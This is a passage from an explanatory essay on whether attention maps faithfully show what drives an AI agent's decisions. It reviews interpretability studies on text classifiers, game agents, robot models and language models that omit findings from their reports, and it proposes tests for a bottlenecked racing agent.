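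The controller has so few inputs that it would be easy to test directly. Researchers could feed it artificial lists of positions with a gap in the middle, shift the gap to the left or right, and record the steering. If the controller uses the gap to steer, it should turn the car towards it. They could then move squares closer to the gap while keeping five on each half of the screen. A controller that compares the number of squares on each half should steer as before, while one that avoids squares should turn away from the nearest ones.

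## Have attention maps passed tests in other systems?

The debate over whether attention maps show what drives decisions began with programs that classify text, for example by deciding whether a film review is positive. These programs turned each word into a list of numbers and combined the lists using soft attention, which gives each word a share of the total. Highlighting the words with the largest shares produces the textual version of an attention map.

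In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested such highlights in *Attention is not Explanation*. They removed words one at a time and found that the change in the output often agreed only weakly with each word's share of the attention. They also kept the trained network but replaced its shares, and for many texts they found replacements that highlighted quite different words and left the output almost the same. They concluded that the original highlights could not be the one true explanation of the output.

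In the same year, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention shares to zero one after another until the classification changed. If the shares ranked the words well by influence, a few removals should have been enough. It often took many, and ranking the words by gradients often took fewer. Removing the top word still tended to affect the classification more than removing a random one, so the shares were a noisy guide to influence.

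Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network learns its attention shares together with its other weights, so replacing the shares for one text at a time creates a combination that training never produced. They instead trained whole networks to give the same answers with different attention. They then gave the original and substitute shares to a simpler network that reads each word in isolation, and the original shares helped it more. On some datasets, a network with equal shares for every word did about as well as one with learned shares. Those datasets couldn't test whether attention explains anything, because the task didn't need attention. They also pointed out that a decision can have more than one valid explanation.

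Some of these objections apply less to the racing agent. In the text classifiers, each word's list of numbers usually included information from neighbouring words before attention was applied, so a large share for "film" could reflect the word "terrible" beside it. The racing agent computes each patch's key and query from that patch's own pixels. Moving weight between two words can also leave the mixture unchanged if both words carry the same evidence. In the racing agent, swapping one selected patch for another always changes the controller's input because no two patches have the same position.

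But a different input may not produce a different action, so Jain and Wallace's question remains open for the relevance claim. Nobody knows how many of the racing agent's ten positions you could swap for others before the car steered differently.

### Forty-six claims about game agents

A saliency map marks parts of an image as important to a network's output, whether or not the map comes from attention. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers on game-playing agents for claims based on such maps and found 46, in 11 papers. All 46 identified the marked regions as the agent's focus, 40 also explained the agent's behaviour, and only 3 came with further evidence.

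| Kind of map | How it is made | Claims | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Calculate the effect of a tiny change in each pixel | 21 | 0 |
| Perturbation | Blur a small region and measure the change in output | 11 | 1 |
| Object | Paint over an object and measure the change in output | 5 | 2 |
| Attention | Display the attention weights | 9 | 0 |

The nine attention claims come from two papers. According to one, a *Space Invaders* agent sets "trip-wires" on both sides of its ship and dodges when a bullet crosses one. According to the other, an agent in the submarine game *Seaquest* focuses on the oxygen gauge as it runs low and then surfaces. Both claims are easy to test by moving a bullet across the supposed trip-wire, or refilling the gauge on the screen, and seeing what the agent does. The survey lists no such test for either claim.

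One of the claims that researchers did test held up. Saliency maps of a *Pac-Man* agent had suggested that it was following a memorised route, so the researchers placed an extra pellet right beside the route. The agent went past without eating it. A saliency map can thus lead to a correct idea, but in this case the good evidence for the idea came from the pellet test.

### Tunnels, scores and enemies

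Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own. They trained an ordinary image-processing network to play two Atari games and made gradient, perturbation and object maps of it. The network had no attention, so their results don't measure how well attention maps perform. They are still relevant because all three kinds of map are calculated from changes to the image. If explanations fail even when based on such maps, there is more reason for caution with attention maps, which involve no such change.

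The first test used *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A gap through the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball clear the bricks from behind. The maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for it. The tunnel became less salient when the researchers shifted the whole wall left and more salient when they shifted it right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the paddle and ball to the far left, but the original pattern didn't return. The tunnel's salience evidently depended on its position.

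This counts against the idea that the agent recognises tunnels in general. The researchers measured the maps and not where the ball went, so the result doesn't show that the agent never aims at tunnels. The test also assumes that a tunnel on the left should matter to the agent as much as one on the right. An agent that had learned to use tunnels only on the right would fail, even though its maps would accurately show what it had learned.

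The second test used *Amidar*, a game similar to *Pac-Man*, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The agent may have been using the score to keep its place in a memorised route. To test this, the researchers reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, usually because it died early, but the score's salience varied over time much as it had with the normal display.

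So the maps correctly marked the score as important, since changing it hurt the agent's performance. But they were poor predictors of how much each change would hurt. For the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in salience ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation.

The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but its appendix gives three of the four p-values as below 0.001. The p-values are consistent with a sample of about 1,000 time steps. Because each step of a game resembles the one before, these p-values overstate the evidence. The main result doesn't depend on statistical significance, because the correlations are small whether or not they are significant.

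The third test checked the researchers' impression that enemies seemed more salient when they were near the player, as one would expect if the agent watched for danger. The researchers recorded 1,000 frames, then moved enemies closer and further away. In the perturbation maps of ordinary play, nearer enemies were somewhat more salient, with correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five still showed a reliable effect, and it was weak (−0.13). The object maps were less consistent in ordinary play and showed no reliable effect when the researchers moved the enemies.

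The recorded pattern must have come largely from something else that varied with distance, such as the player's location in the maze. This conclusion needs some caution because the sample was smaller for the four enemies without a reliable effect. Still, the result shows how someone could watch many hours of play, see a real pattern in the maps, and explain it wrongly.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for generating hypotheses but cannot confirm them. They also warn that their method would work poorly for repeated changes to an agent with memory. This would apply to the racing agent, which has memory.

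### Blurring parts of a robot's view

More recent tests involve vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared attention in one of these models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, with a direct measure of influence. They had trained the model further on 18 simulated tasks, such as closing a jar.

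Their measure, the Interventional Significance Score, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original image and record the action $a^*$.
2. Divide the image into a coarse 7 by 7 grid. Keep each cell with probability $p = 0.3$ and blur the rest.
3. Run the model on the partly blurred image and record the new action $a_k$.
4. Add the squared difference between the two actions to the score of every blurred region.
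5. Repeat with 100 random patterns and divide by the number of times one would expect each region to be blurred.

If $m_{ik}$ is 1 when pattern $k$ keeps region $i$ and 0 when it blurs it, the score of region $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} (1 - m_{ik})\, \lVert a_k - a^* \rVert^2$$

An invented example with two regions, a cup and a wall, shows what the score means. Suppose $p$ is 0.5 and each of the four possible patterns occurs once. The action changes by 0 when nothing is blurred, 1 when only the wall is blurred, 8 when only the cup is blurred, and 9 when both are blurred. The cup's score is (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5 and the wall's is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5.

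The ranking is right, but the wall's score is too high for a region that adds only 1 to the change in action, because the wall gets credit for the cup's effect whenever the model loses both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say the score is suitable for ranking regions. The scores alone don't show how much influence each region has.

They took the comparison attention map from the last block of the model's image encoder. They scored each patch by the same sum that the racing agent uses for patch importance, but π0.5 passes all the patches on, so this is soft attention. The encoder processes the image before the model combines it with the instruction, so the map would be the same whether the instruction was to close the jar or to open a drawer, and it can't show what the model looks for in a particular task.

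In the main test, which covered 1,000 episodes, the researchers altered only the background and other irrelevant parts of the image. They added texture, warped the shapes, or blurred patches. For each episode, they measured how much the action and each map changed. If a map reflects what drives the action, the map and the action should change together.

| Map | Correlation with change in action, lowest to highest of three alterations |
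|---|---|
| Interventional Significance Score | 0.64 to 0.78 |
| Attention | 0.49 to 0.64 |
| Size of each patch's internal numbers | 0.33 to 0.47 |

Attention came second for all three alterations. The gap was wider when the researchers warped images from tasks the model hadn't trained on, with 0.79 for the score and 0.60 for attention.

These are respectable results for attention, but part of the correlation may arise simply because stronger alterations tend to change both the map and the action, even if the map highlights the wrong places. The comparison also favours the Interventional Significance Score, which is calculated from changes in the model's actions and uses the same kind of blurring as one of the three alterations. It would be fairer to cover the regions that each map ranks highest and compare how much the action changes.

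The score does have independent support, though. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the highest-scoring area fell on irrelevant parts of the scene. Across 41 tasks, each run with five random seeds, this share had a correlation of −0.77 with the robot's success rate, so the robot tended to do worse where its actions depended more on the background. They don't report the same correlation for attention.

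Computing the score with 100 patterns takes 5.18 seconds per decision, compared with 0.079 seconds for running the model once. Attention maps take almost no extra computation, which helps explain why people keep using them.

### Similar maps, different dependence

If an attention map shows what a model depends on, changing that dependence should change the map. *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this, although its main aim was to make robots more successful.

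A model like π0.5 works in layers. Each layer reads a list of numbers, the hidden state, and adds an update to it. Zhao and colleagues found that the hidden states behind the robot's actions became less sensitive to the relevant object in the last layers. To counter this, they replaced each update in the last third of the layers with a running average,

$$m_k = \beta\, m_{k-1} + (1-\beta)\, \Delta h_k$$

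where $\Delta h_k$ is the layer's own update and $\beta$ sets how much carries over from earlier layers. For π0.5, $\beta$ varied between 0.25 and 0.55, depending on how steadily the robot was moving. The model's weights stayed the same.

They then painted over the task object with the image's average colour and measured how much the hidden state changed, relative to its size. At the last layer, this sensitivity rose 55%, from 0.056 to 0.087. But the attention maps at three late layers looked almost the same with and without the running average, and the share of attention on the object changed little. These maps came from the part of the model that produces the action, so they are a fairer test of attention than maps from an image encoder.

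The researchers also painted over background areas of similar size. The model was 1.8 times as sensitive to the object as to these controls before the change, and 2.0 times as sensitive after it. That implies sensitivity to the controls also rose, from about 0.031 to 0.044. The running average therefore made the model more sensitive to the image in general, with a slightly larger increase for the object.

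A change in the hidden state doesn't necessarily change the action, but a separate calculation with gradients showed that the predicted action also depended more on the object's pixels in all five versions of the benchmark. The effect on the robot's performance was smaller and less consistent. The average success rate of π0.5 rose from 48.2% to 50.1%, with a large gain in one version of the benchmark and small losses in three others. On a real robot it succeeded in 19 of 40 trials instead of 17, a difference that could easily be chance.

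The comparison is evidence against both completeness and relevance, because two versions of a model had nearly the same map but depended on the object to different degrees. The same objection is stronger for the racing agent, because replacing its controller leaves the map for a given frame unchanged. In kachayev's trial with frozen attention, the map for a given frame was the same for the early controllers, which could barely drive, as for the later ones.

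Zhao and colleagues also tested DTP, which uses attention to find image patches that distract the robot and removes them. In four comparisons with unmodified models, DTP changed the average success rate by +4.0, 0.0, −0.5 and −1.0 percentage points. If attention on those patches had been a major cause of failure, removing them should have helped more consistently.

### Bright spots that do nothing

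Removing patches can have so little effect partly because some of the most strongly attended ones contribute almost nothing. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about images. When such a model produces the word "banana", it attends to the banana, but it also gives high weights to a few patches elsewhere in the image. These patches are the same whatever word the model produces.

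In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely used model, two particular numbers in the hidden state of each of these patches become unusually large. Kang and colleagues count a patch as a "visual attention sink" if one of these numbers is at least 20 times the typical size of the numbers in that state. The same two numbers are also very large for the marker that opens every text, which language models are known to give a lot of attention although it carries little meaning.

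When the researchers removed the sinks, the model's performance stayed essentially the same.

A sink can have a high weight and still contribute little, because in soft attention a patch contributes its weight multiplied by a transformed version of its content. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.6 and transformed content of 0.01, while a patch of banana has a weight of 0.1 and transformed content of 1. The sink adds 0.006 to the mixture and the banana adds 0.1, about 17 times as much, but a map of the weights would show the sink as much brighter.

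The sinks do have an indirect drawback. Attention shares must add up to one, so whatever goes to a sink isn't available for the rest of the image. When Kang and colleagues moved some of this attention to other patches, in the parts of the model that deal mainly with images, performance improved on a range of tasks.

Attention sinks make it risky to interpret attention to the background as distraction. Some of the background attention that *Latent-WAM* took as a sign of interfering noise may have had no effect on the driving model's planning. Testing this would require removing those background patches.

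The racing agent can't have sinks of this kind, because its controller receives positions that aren't multiplied by any weight. The nearest equivalent is a patch selected only because the agent has to pick ten. The portrait in *Doom* may be an example.

### Words written while attending to the right place

The best recent evidence for attention comes from *VAttnPO* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether attention predicts which parts of a model's reasoning matter. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, writes out its reasoning before it answers a question about an image.

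The researchers first gave the model the correct answer and recorded where it attended in the image. They used the 20% of image patches that received the most attention as the reference region. They then ranked the tokens (words or parts of words) in the model's reasoning by how strongly the model had attended to this region just before writing each one. Finally, they hid the top 15% of tokens from the rest of the computation and measured how much this lowered the probability of the model's original answer.

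Hiding the high-attention words lowered the probability of the answer more than hiding the same number of low-ranked or random words. Words near the end of the reasoning might matter more because they are close to the answer, so the researchers also compared high-attention words with other words at similar positions. The high-attention words still had more effect, by an average of 0.85 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.94). If the differences follow a bell curve, the high-attention words had the larger effect in about 80% of comparisons. The study covered 1,429 responses to 200 questions, and the result held for both correct and incorrect answers.

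This intervention had a large effect, but the researchers hid words rather than parts of the image. The result shows that what the model writes while attending to the relevant region has more influence on its answer, but not that the region influenced those words. The comparison also didn't control for the kind of word hidden. A model probably attends to the relevant region more when it writes "red" or "three" than when it writes "the" or "therefore". Hiding "three" would do more damage than hiding "the" to an answer about how many birds are in a picture, whatever role attention played.

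A second experiment supports the idea that the location of attention carries information. Attention was further from the reference for incorrect responses than for correct ones. This gap almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled the reference's values across the image.

Zheng and colleagues then used attention in training, giving more credit to words the model produced while attending to places similar to the reference. The average score on six image benchmarks was 73.5, compared with 71.0 for the usual method. It fell to 70.5 with a shuffled reference and to 68.9 with a reference taken from a wrong answer. Attention thus contains information that is useful for training a model, but this doesn't necessarily make it a faithful explanation. The researchers treat attention as a proxy that needs checking and don't claim that it shows what caused an answer.

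### A robot with a different kind of bottleneck

*Pelican-VLA 0.5* (2026), a report from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, describes the robot model whose design is closest to the racing agent's. The model has 32 learned tokens between perception and action, and the part that produces the action gets its information about the scene only through these tokens.

That makes it a different kind of bottleneck from the racing agent's. The 32 tokens read all the patches through soft attention and pass on a compressed mixture of their contents, which limits how much information gets through without leaving out any patch completely. A dark region on this model's map can therefore affect the action directly, which isn't possible in the racing agent because it limits which patches the information comes from.

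The model's architecture clearly changes its attention map. The researchers compared five versions of the model with the same data and training budget. In the three without bottleneck tokens, attention on the relevant object stayed near chance, even with extra training in predicting future images or matching instructions. In the two with the tokens, attention concentrated on the object that the robot had to handle and on the point of contact, although nobody had labelled the objects or rewarded the model for attending to them. A separate model without the tokens learned to imitate the training actions about equally well, but its attention remained diffuse.

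The measured attention is less focused than the pictures suggest. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the area shared by the high-attention region and an object by the total area the two cover. During training, the overlap with a target bottle rose from 0.054 to 0.124, while the overlap with the robot's own arm stayed at about 0.35. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a bottle covers less of the image than an arm. Even at the end of training, most of the high-attention region lay outside the bottle.

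These comparisons all measure where attention fell after the researchers changed the architecture or, in one case, the instruction. When they told an early version of the model to open a drawer instead of picking up a bowl, its attention moved from the bowl to the cabinet. In these comparisons, they did not cover the bowl or alter the background to see whether the robot's action changed. The evidence therefore shows that a bottleneck makes the map more plausible, but not whether it makes the map more faithful.

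The model's benchmark scores don't settle this either. It succeeded in 91.4% of trials in clean scenes and 91.0% in randomised ones, and the report concludes from the small gap that the model doesn't rely on the scene's appearance. But in the same table, two models without these tokens also scored about the same in both kinds of scene: π0.5 (86.8% and 87.0%) and StarVLA-OFT (88.2% and 88.3%).

Another result fits with what happened in *STAR*. Before training on a new task, the robot often reached for the right object but failed to grasp or place it. After training, it did the task reliably. Yet the attention maps before and after had a similarity of 0.93, where 1 means identical, and their overlap with the target hardly changed. The researchers reasonably conclude that the model already attended to the right object and had to learn what to do with it. This also means that the map could not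 show whether the robot was able to do the task, just as the squares on the noisy background could not show whether the racing agent could drive.

### Which tests bear on a bottlenecked agent?

The table sorts these findings by the kind of map and by what the researchers changed.

| Study | Kind of map | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and Wallace; Serrano and Smith | Soft attention to words | Words or their shares | Attention was a noisy guide to influence |
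| Kang and colleagues | Soft attention to an image | Removed some high-attention patches | Almost no effect on answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Soft attention in an image encoder | Background of the image | Map and action changed together to a moderate degree |
| Zheng and colleagues | Soft attention to an image | Hid the model's own words | Attention predicted which words mattered |
| Zhao and colleagues | Soft attention in the action layers | Hidden states | Dependence on the object changed, map hardly did |
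| *Pelican-VLA 0.5* | Soft attention through 32 tokens | Architecture | Map became more plausible, influence not measured |
| Atrey and colleagues | Gradient, perturbation and object maps | State of the game | Explanations based on the maps mostly failed |

The most direct test of an attention map is to remove what it highlights and see whether the output changes. Only the studies of text classifiers and of attention sinks did this, and both found high weights on things that made little difference to the output. But the sinks were chosen because they looked irrelevant, so the sink result doesn't mean that high-attention patches are usually unimportant.

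None of the studies tested a map of hard selection. Their results about weights, such as shares that can be moved around or sinks that contribute nothing, don't transfer directly to an agent whose controller receives only ten positions. The results in which behaviour changed while the map stayed the same apply to any map made before the last steps of the decision, however the attention is calculated. They therefore apply to the racing agent, whose controller runs entirely after the map is complete.

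## How well does the comparison with human inattentional blindness hold?

Tang and colleagues took a design principle from psychology. They write that during demanding tasks the brain gives most of its attention to what matters for the task and "is temporarily blind to other signals". They describe their agent in almost the same words, meaning that it discards patches of low importance. They also draw on the idea that attention lets people condense what they sense into a code compact enough to keep and base decisions on. In the agent, that code is the list of ten positions.

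This was all the designers needed to build an agent, since a design can work well even if the theory behind it is wrong. But they didn't take up the finding that matters most for reading the map, which is that things people don't notice may still affect what they do. Moore and Egeth had published evidence for this from dot illusions in 1997, and Wood and Simons had replicated their results a year before the agent appeared.

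### Matching the parts

The table pairs each thing psychologists measure with the most similar part of the agent. Residual sensitivity is what people can still tell about something they didn't notice.

| In a person | In the agent | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Patch importance | People can look straight at something and miss it, but the agent always selects its ten most important patches |
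| Attention | Selected patches | People may only weaken what they don't attend to, but an unselected patch supplies none of the controller's twenty numbers |
| Report | Attention map | People answer a question from memory, but a program draws the map directly from the selection |
| Residual sensitivity | Votes of unselected patches | People can sometimes answer questions about what they missed, but the controller never learns how any patch voted |
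| Response in the main task | Action | People's responses vary from trial to trial, but the same frames always lead the agent to the same action |

Residual sensitivity in people and votes in the racing agent are nearly opposites. The best evidence shows that people retain information about things they failed to notice, but the evidence that this information changes their behaviour is weak. In the racing agent, a change in the grass can alter the steering even though the controller has almost no information about the grass.

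The agent trained on random noise is an exception, because the positions of its squares reveal where the road is. An equivalent of the forced-choice question could be to train a second network to guess something about the unselected patches from the twenty numbers. That network should be able to locate the road for the agent trained on noise, but it might do no better than chance at guessing the shade of the grass, even if another shade would have made the car turn differently.

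The two bottlenecks also come at different stages. Lindsay defines attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources, and psychologists usually explain inattentional blindness by a limit on how much people can process at once. The racing agent has no such limit. It compares every patch with every other before it discards any, which takes about 1.7 million multiplications per frame, compared with roughly 2,400 for the controller. Discarding patches keeps the controller small, but the agent has already done nearly all of its visual processing by that point.

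### A record and a report

Nartker and colleagues found that people are cautious about saying they noticed something. An attention map, by contrast, marks ten patches in every frame, even when nothing useful is on the screen.

People may fail to report some things because they forgot them. Forgetting doesn't affect an agent's attention map, because anyone who has saved the frame and the agent's weights can redraw the map and get the same squares.

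Other accidents can affect a person's answer. Nartker and colleagues mention participants who sneeze or blink as the object appears, are distracted by a pet, or press the wrong button. Researchers can therefore learn very little from one person's wrong answer, which is partly why Nartker and colleagues argue for analysing groups. Researchers can also surprise each person only once, but they can show the agent the same frame thousands of times, changing one detail each time.

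Researchers can also use the agent's equations to list the ways in which unselected patches affect its action. In people, they have to infer such effects from response times, errors and brain recordings. Nartker and colleagues cite a study in which an unexpected line pattern produced the same electrical brain response in people who noticed it and people who didn't. In another study, the brain responses of non-noticers did not differ between words and meaningless strings of letters. Such recordings help to show how far the brain processes something unnoticed, but not whether it changes what the person does.

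The attention map records what the agent selected better than a person's report could, but it doesn't show how the controller used the selected positions.

### The cat and the gorilla

People can change what they look for, and that changes what they miss. Hults and colleagues give the example of a guidewire left inside a patient. Radiologists find it obvious when they search for it but easily miss it when they are concentrating on something else.

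Nobody can tell the racing agent to look for a particular object, such as a guidewire, because evolution fixed what its attention step ranks highly. That step also has no memory, so nothing in a race can be more or less expected than anything else. *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (2023) makes a similar point about vision transformers, which are larger networks that apply self-attention to image patches in many successive layers. Information in these networks flows only forward from the image, so goals and motives can't redirect their attention as they do in people.

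The paper also argues that self-attention mostly groups regions that look alike. One experiment used images in which a single item differed from all the others, a difference people spot almost immediately. The networks generally gave more weight to the other items or to the background. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) qualifies the grouping claim. It reports that many of these networks attend more to similar patches in their early layers, but notes that attending to dissimilar patches can supply useful context.

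The results on grouping may not apply to the racing agent, which skips the step where a vision transformer blends each patch with the patches it attends to. The point about goals does apply, because the agent's controller sends nothing back to its attention step.

Inattentional blindness is a failure to notice something unexpected, but most of what the racing map leaves dark is familiar. The agent saw grass in every training race, so the grass is comparable to the wall behind the basketball players, which researchers don't ask viewers about.

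The car stopped when the unexpected video of the cat appeared, whereas people who miss the gorilla keep counting passes. The agent was distracted, which is roughly the opposite of inattentional blindness. The red blob beside the road, which barely affected the car's score, is a better match for the gorilla.

The agent also has no separate state of noticing. *A theory of consciousness from a theoretical computer science perspective* describes an imaginary machine that does. Pieces of information compete for a place in its short-term memory, and the machine broadcasts the winner to all of its processors. When it watches the gorilla film, it broadcasts the instruction to count the white team's passes. The vision processor then gives very low priority to anything black, so the gorilla has little chance of being broadcast, and for this machine, not noticing the gorilla means not broadcasting it.

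Image patches also compete for selection in the racing agent, but the positions of the selected patches go only to the controller, and no instruction changes which patches are likely to be selected. If noticing simply means selection, as the designers' references to blindness suggest, an agent facing an empty room in *Doom* would notice ten patches even if its controller had learned to ignore all of them.

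### The argument from analogy

In the human experiments, people sometimes act on things they don't notice. Bottlenecked agents, like people, select only part of a scene, so by analogy they may act on things that their maps leave out.

An argument from analogy can aim to make its conclusion more probable or to show that the conclusion deserves investigation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). In 1749, for example, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he asked whether it would attract lightning too, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." The argument about agents works well for this second purpose, because it gives us a good reason to test whether the dark parts of an attention map affect an agent's decisions.

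The comparison works much less well as evidence. The encyclopedia describes two conditions that the philosopher Paul Bartha sets for a good argument from analogy. The first is that, in the better-known case, the features that the two cases share must be clearly connected to the further feature one wants to infer. Here, we would need to know that unnoticed things affect people because of how human attention selects information. Nobody has established this, and it is in doubt whether most kinds of unnoticed material affect people at all.

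Bartha's second condition is that the two cases don't differ in a way that breaks the connection, but they probably do. If unnoticed digits slow people down, it's probably because the digits prompt the wrong key press, which means some of their content gets past selection. In the racing agent, the content of unselected patches can't get past selection, so those patches affect the action only by influencing which patches are selected. So the conclusion is true of this agent, but for a reason the human experiments don't provide.

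The same comparison can support the opposite conclusion, that an agent won't be distracted by what it doesn't select, just as people aren't distracted by what they don't notice. This is close to the designers' own reasoning. The similarities between people and agents fit both arguments, so we can't use them to decide which conclusion is right.

Even if a very large study found that unnoticed things have no effect on people, a change in D's vote would still move the white square from A to B in the four-patch example.

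Even if the human effect were large and certain, it would not show whether the regions an agent leaves out affect its actions. That depends on how the agent selects, which we can learn from its code and not from psychology. Consider an agent that always passes on the contents of the same ten squares of the screen. It selects part of the scene and leaves out the rest, so the argument from analogy would apply to it too, yet repainting everything outside those squares could never change its action.

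### Models that leave out what they could report

Language models do give reports, and the closest machine study of omission tested them. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans. Each included a nodule (a small growth in the lung) and a second finding that was life-threatening or otherwise urgent, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. Shin gave every description to four models under three instructions: work up the nodule in detail, report only the nodule, or report all clinically significant findings. Two language models then judged whether each answer mentioned the second finding.

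| Model | Detailed work-up of the nodule | Only the nodule | All significant findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | about 100% |

Shin also tested three larger models on 24 of the descriptions. GPT-5 never mentioned the second finding under either narrow instruction, but only 9 of its answers to the work-up instruction could be compared because it often used up its output allowance on reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the finding in at most 9% of cases, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96%.

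The omissions were less common in descriptions of driving scenes, which contained more obvious hazards, such as a child entering the road. When Shin told the models to report the status of the vehicle in front, they still mentioned the hazard in 58% to 97% of cases.

Shin modelled a second experiment on the gorilla studies, adding a yellow star or a faint disc to chest images and asking models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything in the image. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting ribs, but mentioned it in 96% of its open descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it 54% of the time while counting and in 88% of its open descriptions. The set of twelve images had flaws, including two duplicates and a photograph of X-ray equipment, but removing the flawed images hardly changed the results.

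The size of the gap in the first experiment is less certain, because the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. When Shin reran the work-up instruction and had the judges read the full answers, the two GPT-4o models mentioned the second finding about twice as often as before, but still in only 19% to 20% of cases.

### Why these are failures to report

One could object that a model told to report only the nodule is just following instructions. Shin replies that people also miss the gorilla because they are following the experimenters' instruction to count passes.

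In the gorilla experiment, the researchers ask people after they have counted the passes whether they saw anything unusual. The count alone doesn't show whether someone missed the gorilla. Shin's models never had to answer such a question after their narrow task, so the fact that their answers left something out doesn't show that they missed it. Asking them afterwards wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a model can process the image again before it answers, whereas people have to rely on their memory of the film.

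Shin attributes the omissions to reporting rather than to a bottleneck like the human one. A test that varied the number of questions about the nodule supports this. With one question, answers averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the second finding. With three, they averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the finding 88% of the time. If the task had overloaded the model's attention, more questions should have made the omissions worse. But the OpenAI models never mentioned the finding, however many questions they were asked.

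In the other test, Shin told Claude Opus 4.8 that mentioning anything besides the nodule would count as failure. The model still mentioned the second finding in 96% of cases. Models evidently differ in how readily they volunteer information. This readiness is more like the criterion a person uses to decide between "yes" and "no" than like a limit on attention.

None of this shows what a model detected while it worked on the narrow task. The evidence that it could detect the finding comes from a separate run with a different instruction, which may change how the model processes the scan as well as what it says. Nartker and colleagues avoided this problem by questioning people about the same display they had just failed to report on.

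Shin also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check 24 of GPT-4o mini's reports against the original descriptions. Claude caught every omission but raised false alerts in 3 of 24 cases without a second finding. This is a useful safeguard, but it shows only that the omitted finding was in the description, not that GPT-4o mini had registered it.

Shin didn't measure the models' attention weights, so we don't know whether an attention map would have marked the star. Shin also didn't measure whether the star influenced the models, which would require comparing how a model does its assigned task with and without the object it fails to mention. The study came close to this, because the same models also did the rib-counting task on most of the original images, without the added star or disc. But the judges checked only whether the answers mentioned an added object, not whether the rib counts differed. If the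 models counted a different number of ribs when the star was present, the star would have influenced them even though they didn't report it.

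## How can one test whether a particular map is faithful?

Testing whether the racing agent steers by the road edge requires changing things and watching the steering. The procedure proposed below combines steps from published methods, but nobody appears to have run the whole sequence on a bottlenecked agent.

### Writing the claim so that it can fail

Atrey and colleagues found published claims that no experiment could refute, such as one that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. They recommend stating three things: what is salient, what the agent has learned, and what behaviour follows. For the racing agent, this gives:

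> Patches on the road edge are salient, so the agent has learned to locate the road from the positions of its edges, and its steering follows the edges when they move.

The claim also needs numerical thresholds, chosen before the test. Steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). One might require the car to steer at least 0.05 further left when both edges move four pixels left, and to change its steering by less than 0.02 when only the grass changes.

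The road-edge claim should also be tested against rival explanations. The agent might steer by the red and white markings at the corners, which get the highest importance of all, or rely mostly on its memory of the last few frames. A test is only useful if the road-edge claim and a rival predict different results.

| What to change | Result if the map is faithful | Does the agent's design settle it? | Done on a bottlenecked agent? |
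|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected regions, selection frozen | Same action | Yes | Not needed for this agent |
| Unselected regions, selection free | Same action | No | Yes, but mostly measuring scores |
| Each selected position | Different action | No | No |
| The controller's memory | Same action | No | No |
| The state of the game | Steering follows the road edge | No | In part |
| Random squares instead of the selected ones | Worse driving | Largely | On agents of a different design |

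### Changing what the map leaves dark

The first two tests use the same altered picture. Suppose $X$ is the original picture and $X'$ is the same picture with some unselected grass repainted. The attention step picks the positions $s(X)$ from the first and $s(X')$ from the second. Write $a(X, s)$ for the action the agent takes with picture $X$ and selection $s$, with the controller's memory held fixed. The total change in the action then splits into two parts:

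$$a(X', s(X')) - a(X, s(X)) = \underbrace{a(X', s(X)) - a(X, s(X))}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{a(X', s(X')) - a(X', s(X))}_{\text{through selection}}$$

One can measure the direct part by freezing the selection, which means giving the agent the repainted picture with the positions it selected on the original. Suppose the steering is −0.20 on the original picture and −0.05 on the repainted one. If the steering stays at −0.20 with the selection frozen, the whole change of 0.15 came through selection. If it moves to −0.12 instead, 0.08 came directly and 0.07 through selection.

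The direct part is always zero in the racing agent because the controller receives no pixels, so running the frozen test would only check for programming errors.

Other designs with similar names do need such a test. In *Attentional Bottleneck*, Kim and Bansal (2020) describe a driving network in which information about the road layout bypasses the bottleneck through a second branch. They added this branch because passing the layout through the bottleneck either spread the attention map out or made the driving worse. The road could therefore affect the planned path even if the attention map didn't highlight it.

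*VLA-Trace* shows that separating routes is practical in large robot models too. The study blocked attention at two stages, when the model combined the image with the instruction and when it produced the action. When the model OpenVLA could not attend to the image during the second stage, its success rate on one set of tasks fell from 75.5% to 44%. It presumably still succeeded that often because image information had already entered the model during the first stage.

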